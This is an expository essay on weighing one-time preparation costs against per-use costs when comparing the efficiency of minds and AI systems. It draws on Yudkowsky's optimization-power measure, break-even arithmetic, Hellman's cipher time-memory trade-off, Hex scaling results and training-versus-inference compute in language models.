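# One-time and per-use costs in comparing the efficiency of minds

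## One-time cost, per-use cost and the number of uses

The efficiency of a mind, or of any other system that solves problems, is what it achieves relative to what it spends. The spending has two parts, a one-time cost and a cost for each use. A company trains a language model once, then pays for electricity every time someone asks it a question. A programmer spends months writing a chess program, and a computer then does a little work at each move. Parents and schools spend about twenty years raising and educating a person, who goes on solving problems for decades, and natural selection took far longer to shape the species.

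Anyone who compares the efficiency of two minds must decide how to count the one-time cost of preparing them. Counting all of it against a single task makes a trained mind look extremely wasteful beside a crude one that needed no training. Leaving it out often puts the system with the most preparation first. This choice alone can change how learned systems, hand-built programs, animals and people rank. More careful measurement does not help, because the disagreement is over how to count the cost, not how large it is.

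Accountants also combine one-time and per-unit costs when they price a factory's cars, and most of their arithmetic applies to minds unchanged. But a mind's solutions vary in quality, so they can't simply be counted like cars. Comparing minds therefore requires a numerical measure of how good their solutions are.

### Counting outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, proposed a measure of a system's optimization power in a series of blog posts in 2008. *Optimization* (2008) describes the method, and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives more detail. The method ranks all possible outcomes by the system's preferences, counts those that rank at least as high as the outcome the system reached, and divides that count by the total number of outcomes. The result is the probability that a random pick would have done at least as well. The base-2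 logarithm of its reciprocal is the system's optimization power in bits.

Suppose a courier leaves a depot with parcels for five addresses, finishes at the last of them, and prefers a shorter walk. She can visit the addresses in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. If no two orders have the same length and she picks the third shortest, three orders are at least as good as hers, so a random pick would do at least as well 3 times in 120, or once in 40. Her choice therefore shows about 5.3 bits of optimization power, the base-2 logarithm of 40. The shortest order would show 6.9 bits, the 60th shortest 1 bit, and the longest 0 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good. A one-in-a-million outcome shows about 20 bits. LessWrong's reference page *Optimization* (2026), which Yudkowsky edits, gives 19.9 and describes the figure as how surprising the result would be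 if nothing had been optimizing for it.

Nobody can do the count outside toy cases. Yudkowsky grants this, and treats the measure as an ideal for practical measures to approximate. The measure can also give odd results, as a reader showed with two tasks in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). In the first, a program must output ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million digits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but the song is plainly harder to produce because a few lines of code can output a uniform string.

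Yudkowsky replied that a person sees the short program so quickly that they don't notice the work of inventing it. A searcher that tried strings at random, and learned only whether each was right or wrong, would have more trouble finding the uniform string. The reply seems correct, and it places the difficulty in inventing the program. The few lines of code take little computation to run because somebody has already had the idea behind them.

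### Dividing by resources, or measuring what went before

Bits measure how small a target was, not the effort needed to hit it. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that, judged by bits alone, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best one. Yudkowsky had already seen the need for a second quantity. He recalled a senior AI researcher who wanted to gauge a machine's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky answered with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that lines of code should be counted as lines spent. A machine likewise uses up memory and processing power to reach its result.

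He proposed two alternative remedies. The first was to divide the optimization power by the resources used. The second was to "measure the degree of prior cognitive optimization required" to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. He drew the same conclusion from both: "Intelligence, in other words, is efficient optimization."

Dividing performance by resources used accounts for the per-use cost of running a system. Counting prior optimization accounts for the one-time cost of making it, which includes any search, design or selection that went into the system before it started on the problem. A system can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

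Yudkowsky came close to saying this six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*, where he discussed why people find some feats of computers unimpressive. Someone who sees the obvious program for solving a whole family of problems will give all the solutions together no more credit than writing the program deserves. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a "one-time optimization cost" for its programmers, while the machine had to search afresh in every game. If Deep Blue plays only one game, nearly all the spending is on the programmers' work, but over a million games most of it may well be on electricity.

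*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives an example of how comparing minds only by their computation per use can miss differences in design. One mind gets 40 bits of optimization out of a trillion arithmetic operations, and another gets 80 bits out of two trillion, so both score 40 bits per trillion operations. Yudkowsky doubted that the two were equally well designed and guessed that the 80-bit mind was itself more optimized.

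Some arithmetic supports him. Making a trillion blind guesses and keeping the best one gives roughly 40 bits, and doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit. If a guess took one operation (it would surely take more), the 40-bit mind would be doing no better than chance. The 80-bit mind would be hitting a target about 550 billion times smaller than two trillion guesses could be expected to hit, since those guesses would reach only about 41 bits. Something in how the 80-bit mind was built accounts for the gap, and bits per operation don't include the resources used to build it.

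By then Yudkowsky was calling division by resources "a very naive method", partly under pressure from the economist Robin Hanson, who thought it made little sense. Yudkowsky was willing to settle for an ordering, in which one system beats another if it does better with the same resources. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where efficiency meant computational efficiency. Human engineering counts as more intelligent than natural selection under this definition because it is faster and needs less computation. The wording leaves out prior optimization, which has to be included when comparing minds that differ mainly in how much went into making them.

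### Three quantities

Combining one-time and per-use costs takes three numbers. The one-time cost, F, is what people or processes spend before a system is ready to use, regardless of how often it is used later. The per-use cost, v, is what the system consumes each time it performs a task. N is the number of uses over which the one-time cost is spread. F and v must be in the same unit, such as kilowatt-hours, dollars or hours of work.

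*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to have a small, cheap language model do the work of a large, expensive one. The researchers first ran the large model, the "teacher", on 500 practice tasks from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores, and stored its solutions. The one-time cost of doing this was $29.50, or $0.059 a task. The small model, the "student", then handled new tasks. At each step it received the most similar stored solutions and proposed an action three times. If the three proposals agreed, the system went ahead. Otherwise the teacher decided that step, which happened in about 4 per cent of cases. The per-use cost was $0.024, which covered the student's three tries, the long prompts full of examples and the occasional call to the teacher.

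The F of $29.50 excludes the researchers' time and the cost of training the two models, except for what the models' owners recover through their prices. The v depends on prices from October 2025. Still, the two costs are cleanly separated, because the researchers fixed the store of solutions before deployment to keep the teacher's one-time cost apart from the student's running cost.

### What "amortized" means

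Sarukkai and colleagues call their $29.50 negligible "when amortized over many test tasks". Here, too, amortizing means dividing a one-time cost among later uses. Writers on computing also use the word in two other ways, and confusing these meanings can make a comparison wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimate the "amortized" cost of training large models, by which they mean the depreciation of the chips. A developer still owns its hardware after a training run, but newer chips have made it worth less, and Cottier and colleagues count that loss in value as a cost of the run. They assume that a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year, and under their formula a three-month run costs about 8 per cent of what the chips were worth at its start. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023,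 they estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, and that the amortized hardware plus electricity for the final training run cost $40 million.

The $40 million is already an "amortized" cost, but none of it has been divided among GPT-4's users, so it belongs in F, the one-time cost. A reader who assumed it had already been divided among users would either count the full training cost against each use or leave it out entirely.

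In the analysis of algorithms, amortization means averaging over a sequence of operations. Take a program that keeps a growing list in a block of memory. Whenever the block is full, the program reserves another twice the size and copies everything across. Most additions to the list need one write, but occasionally one needs thousands. Over n additions, the copying takes fewer than 2n writes, so the total is below 3n, or fewer than three writes per addition on average. The copying recurs as long as the list grows, and there is no cost before the first use. The three-write limit on the average holds for a sequence of any length, whereas F divided by N depends on N.

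### Average cost and the break-even number

After N uses a system has consumed F + Nv. Divide by N, and the average cost per use is

F/N + v.

At N = 1, the average cost per use, F/N + v, is F + v, because the whole one-time cost falls on a single task. As N grows, F/N shrinks and the average falls towards v without reaching it. The two terms are equal when N = F/v. If the system has been used far fewer times than that, most of its average cost comes from preparing it. After 100F/v uses, preparation adds only 1% to the per-use cost.

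Take two systems, A and B, that do the same task equally well. They have cost the same in total when

F_A + N v_A = F_B + N v_B,

and solving for N gives the break-even number,

N* = (F_A − F_B) / (v_B − v_A).

The numerator is the extra cost of making A, and the denominator is what A saves per use. For the student system, the extra cost is $29.50, since using the teacher requires no stored solutions, and the saving is $0.059 − $0.024 = $0.035 per task. Sarukkai and colleagues divide the first by the second to get a break-even point of 843 tasks. They calculate a saving of more than $34,900 over a million tasks.

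They also headline a cost 2.5 times lower than the teacher's, which is the ratio of the two per-use costs and leaves out F. On their 134 ALFWorld test tasks, the teacher alone would have cost about $7.90, while the student system would have cost about $32.70 including its demonstrations, or about four times as much. They leave the demonstrations out of the headline figure because they have large batch jobs in mind, and they give the break-even calculation in an appendix. They remark that few academic benchmarks are big enough to show the effect of scale directly. For a reader with 500 tasks, though, the teacher is the better choice if only money matters.

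N* is positive only if the numerator and denominator of the fraction have the same sign, so a break-even point exists only when one system has the higher one-time cost and the other has the higher per-use cost. If A costs more both to make and to run, B is cheaper at every N under any charging rule. It is worth checking for this case before arguing about how to spread past costs.

The order also flips no more than once. The difference between the two totals is (F_A − F_B) + N(v_A − v_B), which is a straight line in N, and a straight line crosses zero at most one time. Below N* the system that was cheap to make is ahead, and above N* the system that is cheap to run is ahead for good. Nobody needs an exact figure for N, then, only to know on which side of N* it falls. (How to count the uses of a system that many people share is a harder matter.)

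All this assumes that v is constant. But v falls for a person who improves with practice, and it may rise for a program whose database grows. In either case, total cost is no longer a straight line in N, and two cost curves can cross more than once. A system that needs retraining every year incurs part of its F each time, and for that part the relevant N is the number of uses between retrainings.

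### Three systems on one task

The crossings can be far apart, as in this invented example. Three programs solve the same kind of problem equally well, and their energy use is measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh).

The search program took 10 kWh to prepare and works out every answer from scratch, using 1 kWh each time. Engineers built the second program by hand in a long project that took 1,000 kWh, and it uses 0.1 kWh per answer. The learned program took 100,000 kWh to train and uses 0.01 kWh per answer. The table gives the average cost per use, F/N + v, in kWh.

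| Number of uses | Search program | Hand-built program | Learned program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1,000.1 | 100,000.01 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 1,000.01 |
| 1,100 | 1.009 | 1.009 | 90.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.001 | 0.2 | 10.01 |
| 101,000 | 1.0001 | 0.11 | 1.0001 |
| 1,100,000 | 1.00001 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.0000001 | 0.10001 | 0.011 |

The search program has the lowest total cost up to 1,100 uses, because (1,000 − 10)/(1 − 0.1) = 1,100. The hand-built program then has the lowest total cost up to 1.1 million uses, because (100,000 − 1,000)/(0.1 − 0.01) = 1,100,000, and the learned program has the lowest beyond that. The learned program's total cost falls below the search program's earlier, at 101,000 uses, when the hand-built program's is still lower than both. Each pair of programs switches order once, so the final ranking is the reverse of the original.

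If we charge the full one-time cost to a single use, the search program is the most efficient, followed by the hand-built program and then the learned one. If we count only the per-use cost, the order reverses. The first ranking is correct for someone with one problem to solve, and the second for someone with an endless supply of them. Most real buyers fall somewhere in between, where the hand-built program is the most efficient over a range of three orders of magnitude in the number of uses.

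Mistakes about N matter most near a crossing, though perhaps less than one might fear. Someone who trains the learned program because they expect more than 1.1 million uses, but gets only 550,000, consumes 0.19 kWh per use instead of the 0.10 kWh that building by hand would have required. Someone who builds by hand and then gets 2.2 million uses consumes 0.10 kWh per use instead of 0.055. In both cases, being wrong by a factor of two raises energy per use by slightly less than a factor of two. Being wrong by a factor of a thousand can raise it far more.

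### Systems that differ in quality

Real systems seldom do equally well. Let each use of a system yield b bits of optimization power. If the tasks are independent of one another, the improbabilities multiply and the bits add, so N uses yield Nb bits at a cost of F + Nv. The efficiency is

Nb / (F + Nv).

System A is ahead of system B when b_A(F_B + N v_B) is greater than b_B(F_A + N v_A). Collecting the terms, A leads when

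(b_A F_B − b_B F_A) + N(b_A v_B − b_B v_A) > 0.

This too is a straight line in N, so the two systems again cross at most once, at

N* = (b_B F_A − b_A F_B) / (b_A v_B − b_B v_A).

When b_A equals b_B, the formula reduces to the earlier one. When N is small, the first bracket dominates and the ranking follows b/F, the bits per use for each unit of one-time cost. When N is large, the second bracket dominates and the ranking follows b/v. The ranking flips as N grows if these two orders disagree.

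Quality therefore affects which systems can overtake others. Suppose A takes 1,000 units to make and 2 per use, while B takes 100 to make and 1 per use. At equal quality, A never overtakes B. Now suppose A yields 30 bits per use and B yields 10. B starts ahead, with 0.1 bits per unit of one-time cost (b/F) against A's 0.03. But A yields 15 bits per unit of per-use cost and B yields 10, so A takes the lead after 700 uses. The effect is smaller in the kilowatt-hour example. If the learned program gave 25 bits per answer and the hand-built one gave 20, their break-even point would drop from 1.1 million uses to about 860,000.

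The formula works with any quantity that adds up across uses in place of b, and successes are often easier to count than bits. On AppWorld, a benchmark of chores across everyday phone and office apps, the student system of Sarukkai and colleagues succeeded at 66 per cent of tasks and the teacher at 83 per cent. Sarukkai and colleagues put the break-even point at 207 tasks, based on $86.73 worth of demonstrations and a saving of $0.42 a task. That figure counts failed attempts the same as successful ones. Counting only successes raises it to about 290 tasks. Even this is too favourable to the student, because it assumes that a failure does no harm beyond the wasted attempt, when an assistant might, for example, delete the wrong messages.

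Dividing bits by cost can favor systems that give poor answers. In a large space of outcomes, a single random guess earns about 1.4 bits on average, and the best of a thousand guesses earns about 10.8. Bits per guess fall from 1.4 to about 0.01, so the most "efficient" policy is to guess once and stop. But twenty answers of one bit each are no substitute for a design that only one candidate in a million could match. Nb/(F + Nv) is therefore a reasonable guide only when all the systems' answers are good enough for the purpose. It is usually safer to set a standard that every answer has to meet and then compare average cost.

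### Keeping to one unit

Every formula so far requires F and v to be in the same unit for both systems. The choice of unit alone can change which system ranks as more efficient, because one-time and per-use costs combine electricity, computation, money and time in different proportions.

Cottier and colleagues broke down the full development cost of four large models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent of it, so counting only kilowatt-hours leaves out nearly everything the developers paid for. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent, and research staff, including their company shares, 29 to 49 per cent.

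Suppose that the costs of the learned program in the example break down in a similar way. Its 100,000 kWh, at 10 cents each, come to $10,000, and if that is 2 to 6 per cent of the total, the program cost between about $170,000 and $500,000. If the hand-built program took two engineers a year, at the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues take as median pay for such staff, it cost $660,000 before any computing. The hand-built program then costs more to make, and probably more to run, because it uses ten times the electricity per answer. The learned program is therefore cheaper from the first use, and there is no longer a break-even point at 1.1 million uses.

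Ranking by time can change the order again. Ten machines working for an hour may use the same energy as one machine working for ten hours, but they finish nine hours sooner. Sarukkai and colleagues found that training the student further on the teacher's solutions worked nearly as well on ALFWorld as their own method, completing 94 per cent of tasks against 96. They avoided it because it can take days and a good deal of debugging, and the $0.024 does not include the time people spend on this. Ranking by the number of arithmetic operations gives yet another order, because an old chip uses more electricity than a new one for the same calculation.

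Market prices can convert most of these into dollars, which is sensible for many purposes. In his exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky objected that prices only pass the problem of valuation on to whoever sets them. The objection hardly matters to a company choosing between two programs, because the company pays those prices anyway. It matters much more when one of the systems is an animal that finds its own food and pays no prices.

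## How spending before use makes each use cheaper

In practice, people usually raise F to lower v. Sarukkai and colleagues, for example, paid for a store of solutions before using their student system. Similarly, a child who memorizes the multiplication table spends some weeks on it and then saves a few seconds on every multiplication. How much preparation is worthwhile depends on N.

### Searching afresh or learning beforehand

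Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022) distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer. Direct optimisation searches for one from scratch for each problem. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from problems to answers beforehand, using solved examples, and then applies the mapping to each new problem. For example, a chess program that works through possible continuations before every move is a direct optimiser, while a neural network that turns a position into a move in one fixed calculation is an amortised one.

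Millidge's formulas come from statistics, where the task is to find the parameters θ of a distribution q that best fits some data x. The direct version is

θ*_direct = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)].

Here argmin_θ means "the θ that makes this smallest", and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The computer repeats the whole minimisation for every new x. The amortised version fits a function f, with adjustable parameters φ, to many solved cases (x, θ*):

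φ* = argmin_φ E[L(θ*, f_φ(x))].

E is the average over the solved cases, and L is a penalty for answers that differ from the stored ones. Once f has been fitted to those cases, solving a new problem takes a single evaluation of f.

One commenter thought the mathematics confusing. The direct formula compares a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over x and θ, where one would expect the distribution of θ given x. This does no harm, because the two differ by a factor p(x) that is the same for every candidate, so the minimum falls in the same place. The commenter was right, though, that the post's amortised formula had θ on the left-hand side when the minimisation is over φ. The commenter also saw no need to tie the distinction to statistics and proposed something simpler. With the problem x written in, it reads:

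direct: g(x) = argmin_{y ∈ A} L(x, y)

amortised: g(x) = f_φ(x), with φ chosen beforehand to minimise the average loss on solved examples.

A is the set of answers that the system has the resources to consider. A direct optimiser's v grows with the size of A, and its F can be almost zero. An amortised optimiser's F includes the solved examples and the fitting of φ, and its v is one evaluation of f, however hard the problem is.

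Millidge thought that networks with a fixed number of layers and no loops were poorly suited to searching internally. Another commenter replied that nobody knows what a search requires, and that such networks might well contain one. A language model that writes out its reasoning also has a loop of sorts, since each word it produces becomes part of its next input. A follow-up post, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), treats direct and amortised optimisation as ends of a spectrum. Whether a network searches internally matters for predicting how it will behave in new situations, which was Millidge's concern. It matters less here, because anyone can measure F and v without looking inside the network.

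The comments also give an example of one-time work replacing per-use work. Suppose a company has a reward model, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. The company can have its language model write 16 answers to every question and return the highest-scoring one, which multiplies v by about 16 and adds nothing to F. Or it can train the language model against the same scores in advance, so that a single answer usually scores well.

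The strongest game-playing programs combine the two. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a trained network gave each possible move a probability, and the search spent most of its effort on the likely ones. A network also estimated who was winning, so the search could stop early instead of playing every line to the end. AlphaZero, its successor, uses the combination for training as well. A search guided by the current network finds better moves than the network does alone, training adjusts the network to imitate them, and the next search starts from the improved network. All the searches done during training count towards F. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes developers training language models in the same way, by using a lot of computation to solve tasks well and then training on the solutions.

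In reply to a question about planning, someone, evidently Millidge, wrote that how best to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of optimisation was an open problem, with no good models yet. Cryptographers had worked out one special case more than forty years earlier.

### Precomputing the answers to a cipher

In *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Hellman (1980) attacked the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then the American standard cipher. DES has a 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 keys, about 7 × 10^16. An attacker who has one block of text and its encrypted form can try keys until one fits, which takes 2^55 trials on average. The attacker can also encrypt a common block, such as eight spaces, under every key in advance and store the sorted results. Finding a key then takes one lookup, but the table has 2^56 entries.

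Hellman found a way to keep most of the benefit with a much smaller table. The attacker encrypts the common block under some starting key and drops 8 of the 64 bits of the result. The remaining 56 bits serve as the next key, so the attacker encrypts the same block under that key, and so on for t steps. The attacker builds m of these chains from different starting keys and stores only the first and last keys of each.

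To break an unknown key, the attacker takes the intercepted block, drops the same 8 bits and checks whether the result is the end of a stored chain. If it isn't, the attacker applies the step and checks again, up to t times. A match identifies the chain, and recomputing it from its start gives the key. Each stored pair therefore covers t keys.

Chains that merge cover the same keys twice. Hellman showed that this becomes wasteful once mt² exceeds the number of possible keys, so he used about t separate tables, each dropping a different selection of bits. Building them takes about 2^56 encryptions. If m and t both equal the cube root of the number of keys, breaking a key takes about 2^37.3 steps, or 170 billion, and the tables fill about the same number of words of memory.

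Exhaustive search has no one-time cost and a per-use cost of 2^55. The break-even number is therefore

N* = 2^56 / (2^55 − 2^37.3),

which is a hair over 2. For a single key, the precomputation costs twice as much as an average search. For two keys the totals agree to within five parts in a million, and from the third key on the tables are ahead. After a thousand keys they have cost about 500 times less. The textbook *Cryptography* makes the corresponding point about a complete lookup table, which saves no work in total if there is only one key to find.

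Each table covers about 80 per cent of the keys it has room for, and t such tables together cover only about 55 per cent of all keys. If the attacker uses exhaustive search for the rest, the break-even number rises to about four.

The break-even point is far higher in dollars, because memory costs more than computing steps. Hellman designed a machine with 10,000 encryption units and 10,000 magnetic tapes that would cost about $4 million. After a little over a year of precomputation, it would break 100 keys a day. He put the cost per key at $10, give or take a factor of ten, against an estimated $5,000 for exhaustive search. But the $10 estimate assumes five years of full use, or some 180,000 keys. If the machine broke only 800, each would cost $5,000, the same as exhaustive search.

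### Treating the precomputation as free

Hellman left the 2^56 encryptions out of his formula for the attack's complexity because a cryptanalyst can do them at leisure, though he did check that they were feasible. The usual formal definitions of security also leave out the preparation, but they don't require it to be feasible. A cipher has "2^128 security" if no algorithm that takes less than about 2^128 steps breaks it with high probability. A program containing an enormous table counts as an algorithm even if nobody could ever fill the table.

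Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, worked out the consequences for several widely used systems, including P-256, an elliptic curve on which many digital signatures depend. The conventional attack takes about 2^128 steps. With a table of about 2^85 precomputed points, an attack takes about 2^86 steps and has a considerable chance of success, so the curve loses about 42 bits of security by the standard definition. Computing the table, however, takes about 2^170 steps. They wrote that "Users have nothing to worry about" because the fault is in the definition.

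By the break-even formula, the table would save computation overall only after 2^170 / 2^128 = 2^42 keys, or about 4.4 trillion. The actual break-even point is higher, because someone breaking many keys by the conventional method can reuse the work done on earlier ones. Bernstein and Lange cite results showing that this divides the computation per key by roughly the square root of the number of keys. At 2^42 keys, the conventional attack would take about two million times less computation per key than it does for a single key, and the table would still be far from breaking even.

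The error also varies from one system to another. Treating precomputation as free shrinks the exponent in the cost of an attack by a factor of 1.5 for elliptic curves but only 1.16 for RSA, another common system. So no single correction will fix every security estimate that ignores F, and such estimates can rank two systems in the wrong order. Scoring minds on per-use cost alone can mislead in the same way, since we have no reason to expect that preparation helped them all equally.

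Bernstein and Lange recommended counting only attacks that somebody could actually construct, and measuring cost as the area of the hardware multiplied by the time it is in use. A huge table takes up a huge area, and signals need time to cross it. Under this measure the P-256 table brings no benefit, even if the work of filling it is ignored. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* also combines steps and memory into one cost, and criticises counting only the work of the processors. Storage doesn't fit neatly into either F or v, because the owner of a table has to house it for as long as it is in use.

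### Training against search in Hex

A cipher is an unusually tidy case, but Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the same tradeoff in a learned system that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The rules are simple, and the board can be any size.

Jones trained about 200 networks using AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pair. From the results he calculated Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. He fixed the scale with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The training took about 500 hours of graphics-processor time in total.

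In training, every search examined 64 nodes, or positions, per move. To measure the trade-off between compute in training and compute at play, Jones took snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search during play from 1 node to 512. A larger search made the same network considerably stronger, so a weaker network with more search could match a stronger one with less. For a given playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the compute needed at play by a factor of about 15. This continued until the search was down to one node, which is effectively no search.

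As a formula, this is

v = kF^(−α),

where k depends on how strong the play must be, and α is the base-10 logarithm of 15, about 1.18.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected a given amount of compute to improve play much more when spent during play than in training. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play over the whole range of positions. Raising training compute from F to 10F adds 9F to the one-time cost and saves 14/15 of v at each move, so it reduces total compute only for a player who will make more than about 9.6F/v moves.

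The exact figure of fifteen doesn't deserve much weight because it comes from one game, one board size and very small networks. Jones acknowledged that some of the patterns he found might be specific to Hex. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found that strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports Jones's finding about training, but not his figure for how much compute during play it can replace.

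### The best split

With v = kF^(−α), the total cost of N uses is

F + NkF^(−α).

More preparation raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is least where its slope with respect to F, which is 1 − αNkF^(−α−1), equals zero:

F = (αkN)^(1/(1+α)).

Substituting this back gives Nv = F/α, so at the best split, one-time spending is α times total later spending. With the Hex exponent, 54 per cent of the compute goes into training and 46 per cent into play. Neither k nor N affects these shares, even though a hundredfold rise in N makes the best F about 8 times larger and v about 12 times smaller.

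*Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, derives the same rule for AI companies. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference (running the trained model), and can make up for a tenfold cut in one with a tenfold increase in the other. Moving to 10 units of each cuts the total from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality. If α is between 0.1 and 10, the two amounts of compute should be within a factor of ten of each other.

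Epoch AI began with a rough estimate. OpenAI's chief executive had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day, or some 36 trillion a year. A large model of the time trained on perhaps 10 trillion tokens, each taking about three times as much computation to process, so training took roughly as much computation as a year of use. Epoch AI called this analysis naive. It leaves out experiments and failed runs, and assumes that one model serves everyone.

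Getting close to the best split does not require a precise estimate of N. With the Hex exponent, misjudging N by a factor of two raises the total cost by about 6 per cent. With the three fixed programs of the previous section, the same mistake could nearly double the cost, because there were no intermediate programs to choose.

The formula makes it harder to rank designers by their products. Suppose two equally skilled designers have the same k and the same α of 1.18, but one expects a thousand uses and the other a million. If each chooses the best F, the system built for a million uses has a one-time cost about 24 times higher and a per-use cost about 42 times lower. It looks 42 times more efficient if only per-use cost counts, and 24 times less efficient if the whole one-time cost is charged to a single use. Both figures reflect how much use the designers expected. A fairer measure of skill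 would be k, which is lower when a designer achieves the same quality at a lower per-use cost for any given one-time cost. However, k is comparable only between systems with the same α.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses Jones's Hex data, gives about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per node for one of his networks, so a 64-node search takes about 264 million. Suppose that training took 10^15 operations, an invented figure but well within the range of his runs. This combination of training and search is best for F/(αv) uses, or about 3.2 million moves. For more moves than that, more training and less search is better. Cutting the search to 1 node, where the Hex curve ends, takes about 34 times more training and becomes the best choice at about 7 billion moves.

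Beyond 7 billion moves there is no search left to remove, so the best F stops growing and spending during play overtakes it. At 70 billion moves, training would be only about a tenth of the total. The only way to save compute is then to make the network itself more efficient to run. All this assumes that the compute per node stays constant, although stronger networks are often larger and need more.

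### The same trade in language models

A language model can also use more compute on a question after training, by reasoning longer or by making several attempts and keeping the best. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, surveyed techniques that trade training compute for inference compute or the reverse. The table gives the widest range they found for each technique, in powers of ten, as reported by Epoch AI. The last two columns are calculated from these ranges using the formulas above.

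| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference | Implied α | Best share before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 37% |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Pruning (removing parts of a trained network) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 | about 50% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 67% |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 59% |

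The implied α is an average over the whole range, so the slope at any one point may differ. The range is by far the widest when checking an answer takes little compute. If a computer can test whether a program works or a proof is valid, a weak model can make a million attempts and needs only one to succeed.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares reasoning models directly. To score 70 per cent on GPQA-diamond, a set of very hard science questions, one model needed 1.6 million tokens, while another with ten times its training compute needed 111,300. The ratio is about 14, close to Jones's 15, although MIRI gives it as 1.4 powers of ten when it is nearer 1.2. The agreement may be luck, because it rests on one pair of points and on tokens rather than compute. Larger models use more compute per token,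 so if the model with more training was about three times larger, it saved only about fivefold in compute, and α is closer to 0.7.

Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times more inference often helps as much as three to ten times more pre-training, which puts α between 1 and 2. But the estimate draws on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it adds no independent evidence.

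Improvements that take little compute after training can also lower k. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviews techniques such as teaching a model to use tools. They typically improved performance by the same amount as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30, for a one-time cost that was always below 10 per cent of the original training cost and often below 0.1 per cent. Most left the cost of inference unchanged, though a few raised it up to a hundredfold. Anyone who fits a curve through models that have had different amounts of this work will mistake some of its effect for a trade-off between F and v.

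Recent theory suggests that α is not constant either. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model that draws several candidate answers and keeps the one a judge scores highest. When the judge is good and the task is easy, drawing more candidates helps more than adding training data, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In the simplified model of *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), training also makes each later attempt more productive. The best policy then puts more into training than a fixed exponent would suggest, until this benefit levels off.

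The expected amount of inference can change which model a developer should train. The usual rule for choosing a model's size and amount of training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, gives the best model for a given training budget but ignores the cost of running it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also fixes an inference budget, so a smaller model can make more attempts at each question for the same money. Under that condition, it is better to "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more data than the rule prescribes. A developer therefore needs to consider v when choosing F.

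### A table of every answer

In Hellman's scheme, doubling the memory cuts the steps needed to find each key to a quarter, until the table holds all the keys and each answer takes one lookup. A full lookup table is the extreme case of preparation, with nearly all the work done beforehand.

The philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) imagines a machine that holds a typed conversation of fixed length. Its programmers have worked out a sensible reply to everything the other person could type at every point, so the machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would behave just like an intelligent person, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence it displayed was its programmers'. If he is right, whether behaviour is intelligent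 depends on how the system produces it.

The usual reply is that no such machine could exist. If a person has 100 sensible things to say at each of 40 turns, the table needs 100^40 = 10^80 entries, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, argued in 2014 that a table able to pass a reasonably long test would not fit in the universe. Block had anticipated this and answered that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, since it concerns what intelligence is. In a 2011 essay, Scott Aaronson, who works on the theory of computation, argued that the resources a system needs are part of what makes it intelligent, because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and a mind does not. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Yudkowsky advised asking where the table came from, because whatever filled it with sensible replies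 must have done the thinking.

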